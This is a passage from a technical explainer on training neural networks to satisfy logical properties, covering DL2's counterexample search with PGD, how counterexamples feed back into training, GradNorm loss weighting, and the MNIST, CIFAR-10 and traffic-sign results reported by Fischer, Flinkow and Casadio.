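Flinkow and colleagues present their search as following DL2, which they say uses PGD to find the worst possible perturbation around an input. That description fits their own objective better than DL2's 2019 objective. L(¬φ) is zero once z violates the property, so the 2019 objective treats narrow and severe violations as equally good.

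Maximising L(φ) was still a natural choice for their comparison because it included several fuzzy logics. The loss of a fuzzy logic is 1 minus the truth value, and "not" turns a truth value a into 1 − a, so minimising the loss of "not φ" is the same as maximising the loss of φ. In DL2, however, the loss of the rewritten negation has a slope on the other side of the threshold. Using one objective for every logic makes the comparison uniform but gives up this advantage of DL2.

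The fuzzy logics in that comparison also have the flat region. Flinkow and colleagues give the statement s ≤ t the truth value 1 − max(s − t, 0)/(|s| + |t|), which is 1 whenever s ≤ t, regardless of the margin. Near an input that satisfies the inequality comfortably, the truth value is constant and the gradient is zero.

Earlier adversarial training didn't have this problem. Mądry and colleagues maximised the cross-entropy of the correct label, which is positive whenever the network gives that label a probability below 1, so an attack on a correctly classified image normally has a slope to follow from the start. The flat start comes from keeping their search but replacing cross-entropy with a loss that is zero whenever the property is satisfied.

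### Random starts and restarts

A common remedy is to start from a random point in the region instead of x. In a box, this means drawing each coordinate uniformly between its lower and upper bounds. A search with restarts repeats the procedure from several random points and keeps the input with the best objective value.

In the worked example, the violating inputs form a triangle that covers about 17% of the square, so a single random start has about a 17% chance of landing in it. From there, a search that maximises L(φ) reaches the worst corner. The chance that at least one start lands in the triangle rises to about 85% with ten independent starts and above 99% with thirty. A search that minimises L(¬φ) can start anywhere in the square and reaches a violation within five steps, unless it lands exactly on f(z) = 0.4, where ξ adds a penalty but no gradient.

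Random starts matter for both objectives when the property compares the outputs at z with the outputs at x. Standard robustness, for example, requires ‖f(x) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ. At z = x the outputs are equal for any network, so L(φ) is zero and flat there. L(¬φ) is positive at x, but the difference between the outputs is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero or undefined and gives the search no direction. A small random displacement normally gives L(¬φ) a slope. L(φ) has a slope only if the displacement changes the outputs by more than δ, in which case the random start is already a violation.

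Random starts that violate the property become rarer as training succeeds. The MNIST classifier that Flinkow and colleagues trained in the ordinary way violated it at about 21% of random neighbours, so a few random starts would often include a usable one. After training with DL2, the figure was 0.56%. If the search maximises L(φ) exactly as they state, nearly all random starts on the trained network have a zero gradient, and the search depends on the few that don't. Minimising L(¬φ) would avoid this weakness, since it has a slope at most of the inputs where L(φ) is flat.

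Flinkow and colleagues used between 3 and 70 random restarts, with 20 to 40 steps each, and doubled the number of steps when they tested the finished networks. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* reports 30 restarts of 20 steps for MNIST and 80 restarts of 50 steps for its drone controller. If every restart runs to the end, each search for a counterexample takes 600 gradient computations per MNIST image and 4,000 per drone input. Such a thorough search is practical for the drone network because it has only two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units.

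### Choosing the step size

In an L∞ ball, N signed steps of size α change each coordinate by at most N · α, so the step count and step size together limit how far the search can go. Fischer and colleagues used 50 steps for robustness on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10, both with ε = 0.3. A search that starts at x needs steps of at least 0.006 on MNIST and about 0.043 on CIFAR-10 to reach the surface of the ball. The paper gives neither a step size nor a starting point, and doesn't mention restarts for training, so readers can't tell from the step counts alone how thorough the search was.

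Large steps can also make the search jump over violations. Suppose a single input z has the property |z − 0.55| ≥ 0.02, so only values between 0.53 and 0.57 violate it. A search that minimises L(¬φ) from 0.3 in steps of 0.1 goes to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, then alternates between 0.5 and 0.6 forever. Steps of 0.005 are small enough to land between 0.53 and 0.57, but 20 of them only get the search to 0.4. A search that starts with steps of 0.1 and halves them once the loss stops improving goes directly from 0.5 or 0.6 to 0.55.

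Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein proposed in 2020, automates this kind of adjustment. According to Flinkow and colleagues, Croce and Hein identified the fixed step size as a particular cause of failed searches. Auto-PGD instead adapts the step to the loss surface during the search, so the user only has to choose the number of iterations. Flinkow and colleagues adopted it because badly chosen search parameters can make a search fail even when the network isn't robust. This matters especially in their comparison, where a step size that suited one logic could have made the others look worse.

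The number of restarts is a second setting that users must still choose, and in practice it ranges from 3 to 70. Auto-PGD also can't move away from a flat starting point by changing the step size, because a zero gradient gives no direction to step in.

*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* modifies Auto-PGD to work with arbitrary hyper-rectangles. Its public code library, *property-driven-ml*, offers both this method and ordinary PGD.

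### What the search costs

Each step needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient, about as much work as an ordinary training step. Fischer and colleagues report that training on neighbourhoods took roughly 10 times as long per epoch (one pass through the training data) as training without the property, and suggest that projection steps can be slow. Judging by their timings for robustness, the repeated network passes are the likelier cause. With 7 search steps on CIFAR-10, an epoch went from 41 to 419 seconds, a factor of 10. With 50 steps on MNIST, it went from 14 to 866 seconds, a factor of 61. Projecting by clipping pixels to a range takes little time by comparison. The Lipschitz condition on MNIST doesn't fit this explanation, since it also used 50 steps but took less than 6 times as long as its baseline.

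DL2's query mode for trained networks uses L-BFGS-B, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss from past gradients and accepts a lower and upper bound for each variable. Fischer and colleagues call it slower but more sophisticated than gradient descent. It runs until the loss reaches zero or time runs out, sometimes restarting from new values. Pixel bounds go directly to the optimiser, which removes 6,144 comparisons from the loss for a 32 by 32 colour image, but distance conditions stay in the loss. On ImageNet photographs, the system solved all ten queries for an image of a chosen class without a distance limit, but only one of ten with a limit. Keeping the distance conditions in the loss may be part of the reason, although the limit also makes the task harder. A query can use the slower optimiser because it searches for one solution, whereas training needs a new counterexample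 for every image in every batch. On MNIST, the queries with a distance limit took 6.4 seconds on average. At that rate, searching once for each of the 60,000 training images in each of 200 epochs would take about 2.4 years if the searches ran one after another. PGD handles a whole batch at once, and even the 866-second epoch comes to about 0.014 seconds per image, including the weight updates.

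## How are the counterexamples fed back into training?

Once the search has found an input z* near a training example x, DL2 changes the weights to lower L(φ) at z*. It then discards z* and searches again with the new weights.

### Algorithm 1

Fischer and colleagues set out the loop as Algorithm 1. Before training starts, DL2 separates the region B from the condition φ on the outputs. It then repeats three steps:

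1. Draw a mini-batch of training examples.
2. For each example x, keep the weights fixed and use PGD to look for a z* in B that minimises L(¬φ).
3. Keep each z* fixed, compute the gradient of L(φ)(x, z*, θ) with respect to the weights, and take a step against it.

The printed algorithm is simpler than the one used in the experiments. Every experiment included a cross-entropy term to keep the predictions accurate and used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. The printed algorithm also draws only one mini-batch per "epoch", which must be shorthand. With batches of 128 images, a full pass through MNIST takes 469 updates, so 200 epochs take 93,800.

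In step 3, φ is the output condition alone. The full property is "z is outside the ball, or the outputs satisfy the condition", and DL2 translates "or" as a product. Inside the ball, the first factor shrinks towards zero as z approaches the surface, where many searches end, so using the full property would suppress the correction for those inputs.

If the search finds no violation, L(φ) is zero at z* and so is its gradient. That example then affects the weights only through the cross-entropy term.

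The counterexample z* doesn't need a label, because the formula determines the correction. Suppose "truck" must score at least as high as "dog", and the network gives truck 0.2 and dog 0.3. A step against the gradient raises the score for truck and lowers the score for dog, whatever the correct class of z* is. Some properties use the label of the original example x, but none needs a label for z*. A formula can also replace the labels entirely. Fischer and colleagues trained a network to compute distances from one node of a 15-node graph to all the others, using only a formula about distances, such as the rule that the distances of two neighbouring nodes differ by at most 1. Its mean squared error was 0.103, compared with 0.0895 for a network trained on the correct distances. This experiment needed no inner search, because the formula referred only to the graphs in the dataset.

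DL2 doesn't keep the counterexamples, because each one is specific to the network weights used to find it. Instead, it searches near every training image once per epoch, or 200 times over 200 epochs.

### The update in the worked example

The earlier example had f(z) = 2z₁ − z₂ and required f(z) ≥ 0.4 in the square of radius 0.3 around x = (0.5, 0.2). We now add a bias b, which starts at 0, and let training change all three numbers:

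f(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + b

A search that maximises L(φ) ends at the corner z* = (0.2, 0.5), where f is −0.1 and L(φ) is 0.5. The gradient of L(φ) = 0.4 − f(z*) is −0.2 with respect to w₁, −0.5 with respect to w₂ and −1 with respect to b. One gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights to (2.02, −0.95) and the bias to 0.1. This raises f(z*) to 0.404 − 0.475 + 0.1 = 0.029.

That is an improvement at one input, and another corner could in principle have become the worst. For a linear function we can check this exactly. Lecture notes from MIT derive the largest change that an L∞ perturbation can make to a linear function, which is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The lowest value of f in the square is therefore

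w·x + b − ε‖w‖₁ = 0.82 + 0.1 − 0.3 · 2.97 = 0.029

The worst input is still (0.2, 0.5), and 0.029 is below 0.4, so the property fails and the loop must go on.

| Updates | Weights | Bias | Lowest f in the square | f at x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, −1) | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | (2.02, −0.95) | 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.92 |
| 2 | (2.04, −0.90) | 0.2 | 0.158 | 1.04 |
| 3 | (2.06, −0.85) | 0.3 | 0.287 | 1.16 |
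| 4 | (2.08, −0.80) | 0.4 | 0.416 | 1.28 |

After the fourth update, the property holds throughout the square.

DL2's own search minimises L(¬φ) and stops at the first violation it finds, which is (0.3, 0.4) with steps of 0.1. Training on these milder violations also takes four updates here. The first two updates use (0.3, 0.4). By the third, that point satisfies the property, so the search continues to the corner. The size of the violation makes little difference to the update because the slope of max(0.4 − f, 0) with respect to f is −1 for any violation.

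As a side effect, the updates have raised f(x) from 0.8 to 1.28 (last column of the table). If 0.8 was the correct value, the network has become less accurate at x. It could satisfy the property and still be accurate there, since weights of (0.8, −0.4) and a bias of 0.48 give f(x) = 0.8 and a lowest value of 0.44. The property's gradient alone doesn't lead to these parameters, so training also needs the prediction loss.

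### Why the update treats the found input as a constant

Changing the weights also changes which input the search would find. A full derivative of the loss would account for this movement:

dL/dθ = ∂L/∂θ + (∂z*/∂θ)ᵀ · ∂L/∂z

DL2 uses only the first term. This makes no difference in the worked example, because the worst input is at a corner and stays there as long as the weights keep their signs.

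Danskin's theorem, published in 1967, extends this to other functions. Let m(θ) be the maximum of L(θ, z) over z in B. Suppose B is closed and bounded, L and its gradient with respect to θ are continuous, and only one input z* attains the maximum. Then the gradient of m is the gradient of L at z*, with z* held constant. If several inputs tie for the maximum, m may have no gradient, but its slope in a direction h is the largest value of h · ∇L(θ, z) over the tied inputs, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ.

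Training a real network violates these conditions in several ways. Cevher (2024) points out in lecture slides that the loss is not continuously differentiable when the network uses ReLU, the function max(a, 0), whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a = 0. DL2's max(s − t, 0) has the same kind of kink. The maximum can fall exactly on a kink, even though a randomly chosen input almost never does. If the loss is made of flat pieces, any isolated peak inside the ball has to lie where pieces meet.

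PGD also finds only an approximate maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem then does not strictly apply, but says adversarial training seems to work well in practice against the kind of perturbation used in training. According to *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a clearly suboptimal inner solution can make the weight update misleading, and people usually stop the search early instead of looking for the best solution.

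The theorem also requires the inner search and the outer update to use the same function. DL2 searches with L(¬φ) but updates with L(φ), so the theorem doesn't justify treating its update as a step that reduces the worst-case loss. Flinkow and colleagues use the constraint loss for both, which fits the theorem better.

Mądry and colleagues gave a weaker argument that also covers approximate searches. They apply the theorem only to a smaller part of the ball in which z* is the worst input. An update at z* should then at least reduce the loss at a real adversarial example.

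### When correcting one input makes another worse

Mądry and colleagues also drew a stronger conclusion from the theorem, that a small step against the gradient at z* lowers the worst loss if z* attains the maximum and that gradient is not zero. Latorre and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. The conclusion can fail because several inputs can attain the maximum and the best direction for the weights depends on all of them, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) summarises.

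Training on one counterexample can increase the worst loss over all inputs, even for a function of one input. Let f(z) = wz + b with w = b = 0, and require f(z) ≥ 0.4 for every z between −2 and 2. Every input violates the property by 0.4, so the search may return any of them. Suppose it returns z = 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, one gradient step changes w to 0.2 and b to 0.1, which raises f(2) to 0.5. But f(−2) falls to −0.3, so the worst loss rises from 0.4 to 0.7. A smaller learning rate would still increase it, but by less. Raising b alone would have reduced the loss at every input.

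In this case the loop recovers. The next search returns z = −2, and the update sets w back to 0 and raises b to 0.2. If the search then picks 2 and −2 again, the worst loss goes from 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2, 0.5 and finally 0. A single step that raises the worst loss is therefore weak evidence that training will fail.

But recovery isn't guaranteed. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that alternating between attack and training may never converge, even for a linear classifier. The proof doesn't directly apply to DL2, because it assumes that each side plays its best response to the other, which is a more drastic change than DL2's single small step. However, the paper also reports non-convergence in experiments.

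Latorre and colleagues propose a remedy called Danskin's Descent Direction, which finds several adversarial examples and computes a weight update from all of them. In the small example, using z = 2 and z = −2 together leaves w at 0 and raises b. Each update takes more computation because of the extra examples.

### Balancing the property against accuracy

The loss that Flinkow and colleagues minimise has two parts:

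λ_P · L_P(x, y) + λ_C · L(φ)(x, z*)

L_P is the cross-entropy on the original image, and the weights λ_P and λ_C set the importance of accuracy and the property, respectively. Mądry's form of adversarial training applies cross-entropy only to the perturbed image.

*Property-driven Training* (Casadio, Daggitt and colleagues, 2021) compares training methods on small networks with one hidden layer, using Fashion-MNIST and a ten-class version of the German traffic signs dataset. On the traffic signs, ordinary training reached 92.4% accuracy and adversarial training 83.5%. A network trained with full weight on the original image and a weight of 0.2 on the cross-entropy at the perturbed image also reached 92.4%. Adversarial training applies the same kind of loss to the perturbed image, so most of its drop in accuracy seems to come from how much weight that loss gets.

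The simplest approach is to fix the loss weights before training. Fischer and colleagues gave the constraint loss a weight λ of 0.2 for most MNIST and Fashion-MNIST properties, but 0.01 for a property about points on the line between two images. On CIFAR-10, λ ranged from 0.04 to 0.2. They don't explain how they chose these values. A λ that works well for one property may not suit another because DL2's loss depends on the scale of the quantities in the formula. Rewriting a property in terms of raw scores instead of probabilities can change its loss by a large factor.

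Casadio and colleagues raise a different objection to these weights. A robustness property often refers to the true label, for example by requiring the correct class to keep a high probability. If the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the ball around x, the constraint loss still penalises it. The loss weighted by λ_C then also rewards accuracy, so the two weights no longer separate accuracy from robustness. Casadio and colleagues recommend comparing the output at z with the network's current output at x, as Flinkow and colleagues did in their standard robustness property.

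Grid search tries several weights, with a full training run for each, and keeps the best. Flinkow and colleagues used it in their 2023 comparison but later judged it slow and unlikely to find the optimal values. They replaced it with GradNorm, which Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017) designed for networks that learn several tasks at once.

GradNorm adjusts the weights during training. For each loss i, it measures Gᵢ, the length of the gradient of the weighted loss λᵢLᵢ with respect to chosen network weights. It also computes how much of its initial value each loss still has, and divides this by the average over all the losses to get rᵢ. A loss that is falling more slowly than the others has an rᵢ above 1. GradNorm then changes the λs to reduce

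Σ | Gᵢ − Ḡ · rᵢ^α |

where Ḡ is the average gradient length and the user chooses α. For example, suppose the prediction loss has a gradient length of 0.5 and has fallen to 20% of its initial value, while the constraint loss has a gradient length of 2 and has fallen to 60%. The average length is 1.25, and the two r values are 0.5 and 1.5. With α = 0, both losses have a target length of 1.25, so GradNorm would reduce the weight of the property considerably. With α = 1, the targets are 0.625 and 1.875, and the weights change much less because the property is behind and needs a stronger gradient.

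Chen and colleagues report that GradNorm matches or beats exhaustive grid search with only α left to tune. *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) notes that measuring the gradients requires an extra backward pass for each task, though users can save time by measuring them for only some of the network's weights. Measuring the gradients takes little compute compared with a search of 20 or more steps.

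GradNorm has two possible drawbacks when one of the "tasks" is a DL2 property. If no search in a batch finds a violation, the constraint gradient is zero, and no value of λ_C can bring it to its target. GradNorm is also meant to make the losses fall at similar rates, which may not be the trade-off the user wants. In *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine-Learnt Models*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan used GradNorm with DL2 to train networks on traffic signs. Satisfaction of the property rose from 22.15% to 84.12%, but accuracy fell from 56.73% to 31.92%, which few users would accept. However, the baseline was already weak, and their longer comparison on the same dataset shows almost no loss of accuracy.

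The balance also depends on when the constraint loss is introduced. For two of their properties, Flinkow and colleagues trained without it for the first ten epochs, so that the networks could classify images reasonably well before training on counterexamples began.

### What the loop costs

Fischer and colleagues report that epoch time increases roughly twofold for properties checked only on training images and tenfold for neighbourhood properties. Checking robustness between training images raised the time per epoch from 7.3 to 13.1 seconds on MNIST and from 40 to 101 seconds on CIFAR-10. The increase varies much more for neighbourhood properties. The line-segment property only about doubled the time on Fashion-MNIST, whereas 200 epochs of robustness training on MNIST take 48 hours on one graphics card instead of 47 minutes.

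Flinkow and colleagues trained for only 50 epochs. To make searches of up to 40 steps and 70 restarts practical, they used batches of 1,024 to 4,096 images, which let the graphics card run many searches at once. All their training experiments together took just under 59 hours. Larger batches mean fewer weight updates, however. On MNIST, 50 epochs with these batch sizes come to between 750 and 2,950 updates, compared with 93,800 in the DL2 experiments. The search for each counterexample is therefore more thorough, but training uses counterexamples to adjust the weights far fewer times.

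### Random augmentation

Data augmentation is an alternative that takes much less computation. It adds altered copies of the training images to the dataset with their original labels, and needs no formula or inner search. However, it assumes that the labels are still right, and it can't express a rule such as "truck above dog" that leaves the correct class open.

Casadio and colleagues compared data augmentation with constraint training. For augmentation, they added two images from the L∞ ball of radius 0.1 around each training image, chosen either at random or with the single-step gradient method from 2014. For constraint training, they used PGD with DL2's loss. They then attacked all the networks with PGD.

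Constraint training defended better than either kind of augmentation. The augmented networks did even worse than the baseline, which surprised Casadio and colleagues. Augmentation did slightly improve ordinary accuracy, so choosing a method by test accuracy alone would have led to a weaker defence. On the traffic signs, accuracy was 92.4% for the baseline, 92.8% for augmentation with random images and 94.5% for augmentation with gradient-chosen ones.

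The comparison isn't entirely even. The main attack looked for large changes in the output, which the constraint penalised directly, whereas augmentation only teaches the network to keep the same label. Casadio and colleagues report the same pattern for attacks based on other definitions of robustness, so this mismatch probably doesn't fully explain it. The methods also used different numbers of perturbed images, with augmentation adding two per original and constraint training searching for them throughout its 100 epochs.

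Their random tests suggest that random sampling would also be a poor replacement for the search in DL2's loop. Randomly drawn neighbours satisfied standard robustness in 100% of cases and another version of robustness in more than 98%. L(φ) is zero at points that satisfy the property, so these samples would give the network almost nothing to learn from.

### Keeping the counterexamples

Another option is to store the violations and train on them repeatedly. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018) describes a system that adds only misclassified images to the training set and records information about them in an "error table". The system can analyse this table to generate more images that are likely to fool the network. In experiments on object detection networks, this method worked better than classic augmentation. The paper attributes the improvement to information in the misclassified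 images that the network had not learned from the original data.

*VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for testing systems with AI components, includes the same scheme. Its experiments use computer-generated road scenes and obtain new training images in three ways: picking them at random from the error table, picking them by similarity to one another, or generating them from the main patterns of variation in the table.

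Storing old counterexamples reduces the number of searches needed, since training on one again takes about as much computation as training on an ordinary image. It can also stop the network from repeating old mistakes. In the example with inputs between −2 and 2, a store that contained both endpoints would stop w from swinging back and forth, because the two corrections to w cancel whenever both endpoints violate the property equally.

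Stored inputs go out of date. After four updates in the first worked example, (0.2, 0.5) satisfies the property, and DL2's loss there is zero. Training on a store full of such points takes time without changing the weights, while new violations may appear elsewhere. The single-step augmentation in Casadio's experiments is close to a fixed store, and it did not make the networks robust to PGD. This is weak evidence against stores in general, because the single-step method is a poor search and the stores in the other two papers can grow.

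Counterexample-guided repair builds up a store of counterexamples, often from a verifier, and adjusts the network until no more are found. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) proved that this process always stops for some simpler models, but that it may never stop in a general setting. They could not determine whether it always stops for neural networks.

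## How much does training on counterexamples improve the measured results?

Training on counterexamples usually makes violations much harder to find. In the main experiments, the share of test images near which a search finds no violation often rises from almost zero to between 58% and 99%, though ordinary accuracy sometimes falls by several percentage points. The significance of these gains depends on what the researchers measured and how strict the property is.

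### Three measures

Casadio and colleagues separate three questions about a property: whether it holds, how easily an attacker can find a violation, and how often an average user will run into one. Only a proof can settle the first. For the other two, they defined measures that Flinkow and colleagues used alongside ordinary accuracy in their 2024 comparison. Let X be the test set and N(x) the class the network predicts for x. A bracket [·] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

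- Prediction accuracy = (1/|X|) Σ [N(x) = y]
- Constraint accuracy = (1/|X|) Σ [φ holds at z], where z is a random point of B(x; ε)
- Constraint security = (1/|X|) Σ [φ holds at z*], where z* is the point that the search returns

Prediction accuracy doesn't measure whether the network satisfies the property. Constraint accuracy estimates how often random noise leads to a violation. This can be rare even when violations exist near every image, because they can take up so little of the 784-dimensional ball around an image that random sampling never finds one.

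Constraint security is usually the harder test. If the property holds around an image, no search can find a violation there, so constraint security is never lower than the true share of images with the property. It can be much higher, because a poor search can miss violations that exist. It counts a violation by 0.001 the same as one by 0.9. A network that gives every image the same output scores 100% on some robustness properties without recognising anything, so constraint security means little without prediction accuracy.

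### DL2's results from 2019

Fischer and colleagues compared networks with ordinary training to networks trained on each property as well. These are their results for neighbourhood properties, in per cent, before and after adding the property:

| Property | Dataset | Prediction accuracy | Property satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | MNIST | 99.56 → 99.60 | 0.00 → 99.96 |
| Robustness | Fashion-MNIST | 92.56 → 92.93 | 0.00 → 99.91 |
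| Robustness | CIFAR-10 | 92.18 → 92.18 | 0.00 → 99.95 |
| Lipschitz condition | MNIST | 99.62 → 99.56 | 0.00 → 100.00 |
| Lipschitz condition | Fashion-MNIST | 92.79 → 81.10 | 0.00 → 98.64 |
| Lipschitz condition | CIFAR-10 | 92.11 → 92.05 | 0.00 → 99.55 |
| Class similarity | CIFAR-10 | 91.89 → 88.99 | 50.47 → 99.42 |
| Line segment | MNIST | 98.27 → 97.60 | 17.58 → 42.19 |
| Line segment | Fashion-MNIST | 88.58 → 87.77 | 21.24 → 53.16 |

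Fischer and colleagues call the last column "constraint accuracy" but don't define it. Casadio and colleagues interpret it as what they call constraint security. Each result comes from whichever of the last 25 of 200 epochs had the highest product of the two percentages. The paper mentions no separate validation images for this choice, so the figures may be slightly too high. It also doesn't report how much results vary between repeated runs. But its six CIFAR-10 baselines, which all had the same ordinary training, range from 91.39% to 92.18%, so a change in accuracy of less than a percentage point could be due to chance.

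The robustness property requires the log-probability of the correct class to stay above 0.52 throughout an L∞ ball of radius 0.3. No network can satisfy the property as printed, because a log-probability is never above 0. Casadio et al. and Flinkow et al. both read the threshold as a probability of 0.52.

This property would be very hard to satisfy for colour photographs. If all the pixel values of a photograph lie between 0.2 and 0.8, its ball contains the grey image with every value at 0.5. The balls of two such photographs from different classes both contain that grey image, and no network can give both classes a probability above 0.52 on the same image.

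The results don't fit this reading either. A class with a probability above 0.52 is the predicted class, and the original image belongs to its own ball. The network must therefore classify the original image correctly wherever the property holds, so satisfaction can't exceed prediction accuracy on the same images. Yet the table has 99.95% satisfaction and 92.18% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and satisfaction also exceeds accuracy on the other two datasets.

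Fischer and colleagues must have measured something else. They may have used the network's own prediction instead of the correct label, or measured satisfaction on the training images. Or the threshold may apply to the raw score of the correct class, as it does in the example they use to explain the search. That property is far easier to satisfy, because a network can add 100 to all ten scores without changing any probability. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge this loophole in a raw-score property of their own. Training raised the measured result from 0 to 99.95%, but this is weak evidence that the network can still recognise photographs after changes of 0.3.

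**Lipschitz condition.** Fischer and colleagues applied the Lipschitz condition to the raw scores. They set L to 0.1 on MNIST, 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.0 on CIFAR-10, so the three results are not directly comparable. On MNIST, the condition allows the raw scores of two images at an L2 distance of 10 to differ by at most 1.

Prediction accuracy depends only on which score is largest, so dividing all the scores by 100 leaves every prediction the same while making the network's output change 100 times more slowly. An ordinary network could therefore satisfy the condition after enough rescaling, although its ten probabilities would become nearly equal. The condition limits confidence, so a network that does well on it hasn't necessarily learned anything new about images.

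The property therefore didn't make the drop from 92.79% to 81.10% on Fashion-MNIST unavoidable. Something in the training caused it, perhaps the conflict between cross-entropy, which rewards large differences between scores, and a constraint loss that penalises them. It is unclear why there was almost no drop on MNIST under a smaller L.

**Class similarity.** The full property adds four rules to the one about cars, trucks and dogs. For example, a deer must score higher as a horse than as a ship. The required margin is 1.0 in raw score, again within a radius of 0.3. The rules cover only cars, deer, planes, dogs and cats. CIFAR-10 has equally many test images in each of its ten classes, so the property holds automatically for half of the images. If the measure counts those images as successes, as the baseline of 50.47% suggests, the baseline network satisfied the property on only about 1% of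 the images that a rule covers, and training raised this to nearly 99%. The improvement on those images would then be about twice the one shown in the table. Prediction accuracy fell by about three points.

For the line segment property, Fischer and colleagues compressed each image to 40 numbers, then took pairs of nearby images with different labels. They required the output at every point between the two images to resemble a mixture of the two images' outputs, in the same proportions as the point mixes the images. The cross-entropy between the output and this mixture had to stay below 1.5.

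This threshold is fairly loose for a network that is certain about both images. The network may switch abruptly from the first class to the second anywhere between 22% and 78% of the way along the line, since −log 0.22 is about 1.5. The rule mainly forbids switching outside that range or passing through a third class. Even so, training reached only 42.19% on MNIST and 53.16% on Fashion-MNIST.

One possible reason is the property's very low weight in the loss. Another is that the search varies only one number, the position on the line, so it is less likely to overlook a violation than a search over 784 pixels. These modest figures may be more accurate than the 99% figures above them.

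### Standard robustness and traffic signs

Flinkow and colleagues trained networks for standard robustness, with the same 0.1 limit on changes in probability as in their test of the ordinary MNIST classifier. The radius was again 0.4 on MNIST, and 0.2 on Fashion-MNIST. They reported results from the epoch in the last tenth of training that had the highest product of prediction accuracy and constraint security.

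| Dataset | Training | Prediction accuracy | Constraint accuracy | Constraint security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.17% | 79.41% | 0.02% |
| MNIST | DL2 | 92.97% | 99.44% | 80.82% |
| MNIST | Fuzzy logic | 91.02% | 100.00% | 93.47% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.79% | 55.81% | 0.02% |
| Fashion-MNIST | DL2 | 79.22% | 99.66% | 58.14% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fuzzy logic | 75.23% | 99.55% | 86.89% |

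The MNIST radius is close to the largest that makes sense, because a change of 0.5 to each pixel could turn every digit into the same grey square. Most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a change of 0.4 still leaves the dark ones darker than the light ones.

On Fashion-MNIST, the two trained networks have almost the same constraint accuracy, which is measured at random neighbours, but their constraint security differs by nearly 29 points.

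Fuzzy logic has higher constraint security on both datasets, and DL2 has higher prediction accuracy. We can compare them by the share of images that a network both classifies correctly and keeps stable. The table doesn't give this share, but we can calculate its limits from the figures there. On MNIST it is between 73.8% and 80.8% for DL2 and between 84.5% and 91.0% for fuzzy logic. On Fashion-MNIST it is 37.4–58.1% for DL2 and 62.1–75.2% for fuzzy logic. Fuzzy logic therefore has the higher share on both datasets, however much the two kinds of error overlap, provided the counterexample searches were equally good.

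The slopes of the two losses suggest a reason. If an output changes by d, DL2's loss is d − 0.1, with a slope of 1 for every violation. The fuzzy loss is (d − 0.1)/(d + 0.1), whose slope is 5 just above the threshold and less than 0.2 at d = 1. Compared with DL2, the fuzzy loss therefore gives much more relative weight to small violations, which are the ones that remain late in training. GradNorm doesn't remove this difference, because it adjusts only the total weight of the constraint loss.

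Gains on one definition of robustness don't necessarily carry over to another. Casadio and colleagues found that training a network to keep the correct class's score high didn't improve its defence against attacks that look for large changes in the output. Training it to limit those changes didn't help keep the correct class's score high either.

The traffic-sign experiment used a more complex formula. Flinkow and colleagues divided the signs into six groups, such as speed limits and danger signs, and required the total probability of each group to be at most 2% or at least 98%. The radius was 16/255, or about 0.06.

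| Training | Prediction accuracy | Constraint security |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.66% | 63.61% |
| DL2 | 98.27% | 88.61% |
| Product | 98.27% | 92.77% |
| Yager | 98.23% | 93.08% |
| Gödel | 98.32% | 93.58% |
| Łukasiewicz | 98.05% | 94.21% |

Ordinary training already does fairly well here because the radius is small and a network can satisfy the rule by being confident, even when it chooses a sign from the wrong group. The remaining violations are images where a small change leaves the network undecided between groups, and training on counterexamples removes most of these.

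### Why accuracy sometimes falls

Training for standard robustness lowered prediction accuracy by 6 to 8 points on MNIST and 11 to 15 on Fashion-MNIST, while training on the traffic-sign rule lowered it by less than one point. Fischer and colleagues and Flinkow and colleagues both link such losses to *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, a 2018 paper by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues.

Tsipras and colleagues explain the conflict with a simple model in which an input has one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and a small change can't reverse it. Each of 10,000 weak features is mostly noise, with a standard deviation of 1, but leans towards the label by 0.03 on average. Their sum leans towards the label by 300, with a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that adds them up is right about 99.9% of the time. If an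 attacker shifts each weak feature by 0.06 away from the label, the same classifier is wrong about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. In this model, the robust classifier is therefore about five points less accurate when there is no attack, and more training data would not change that.

The explanation fits standard robustness on Fashion-MNIST quite well. Telling a shirt from a coat may depend on faint differences in shade, which changes of 0.2 per pixel can erase. A network trained to ignore such differences will misclassify more clothes.

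It also suggests that accuracy should drop little or not at all when the property doesn't require the network to give up useful information. The traffic-sign rule is an example. Another is Casadio and colleagues' training for standard robustness with a radius of 0.1. The property was weak, because it let the outputs change by 10 on a scale from −100 to 100. Accuracy stayed at 88.2% on Fashion-MNIST and rose from 92.4% to 93.3% on traffic signs. Training with their Lipschitz condition, which limited the change to 1 at the edge of the same ball, lowered accuracy on Fashion-MNIST to 86.6%.

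Training on a property can even improve accuracy if the property supplies information that the labels lack. Fischer and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 network with labels on only 20% of the training images. For another 60%, which had no labels, they required the network to give each group of related classes a very high or very low total probability. Prediction accuracy rose from 45.20% to 47.40%. The experiment did not search for counterexamples, so the gain came from the property itself.

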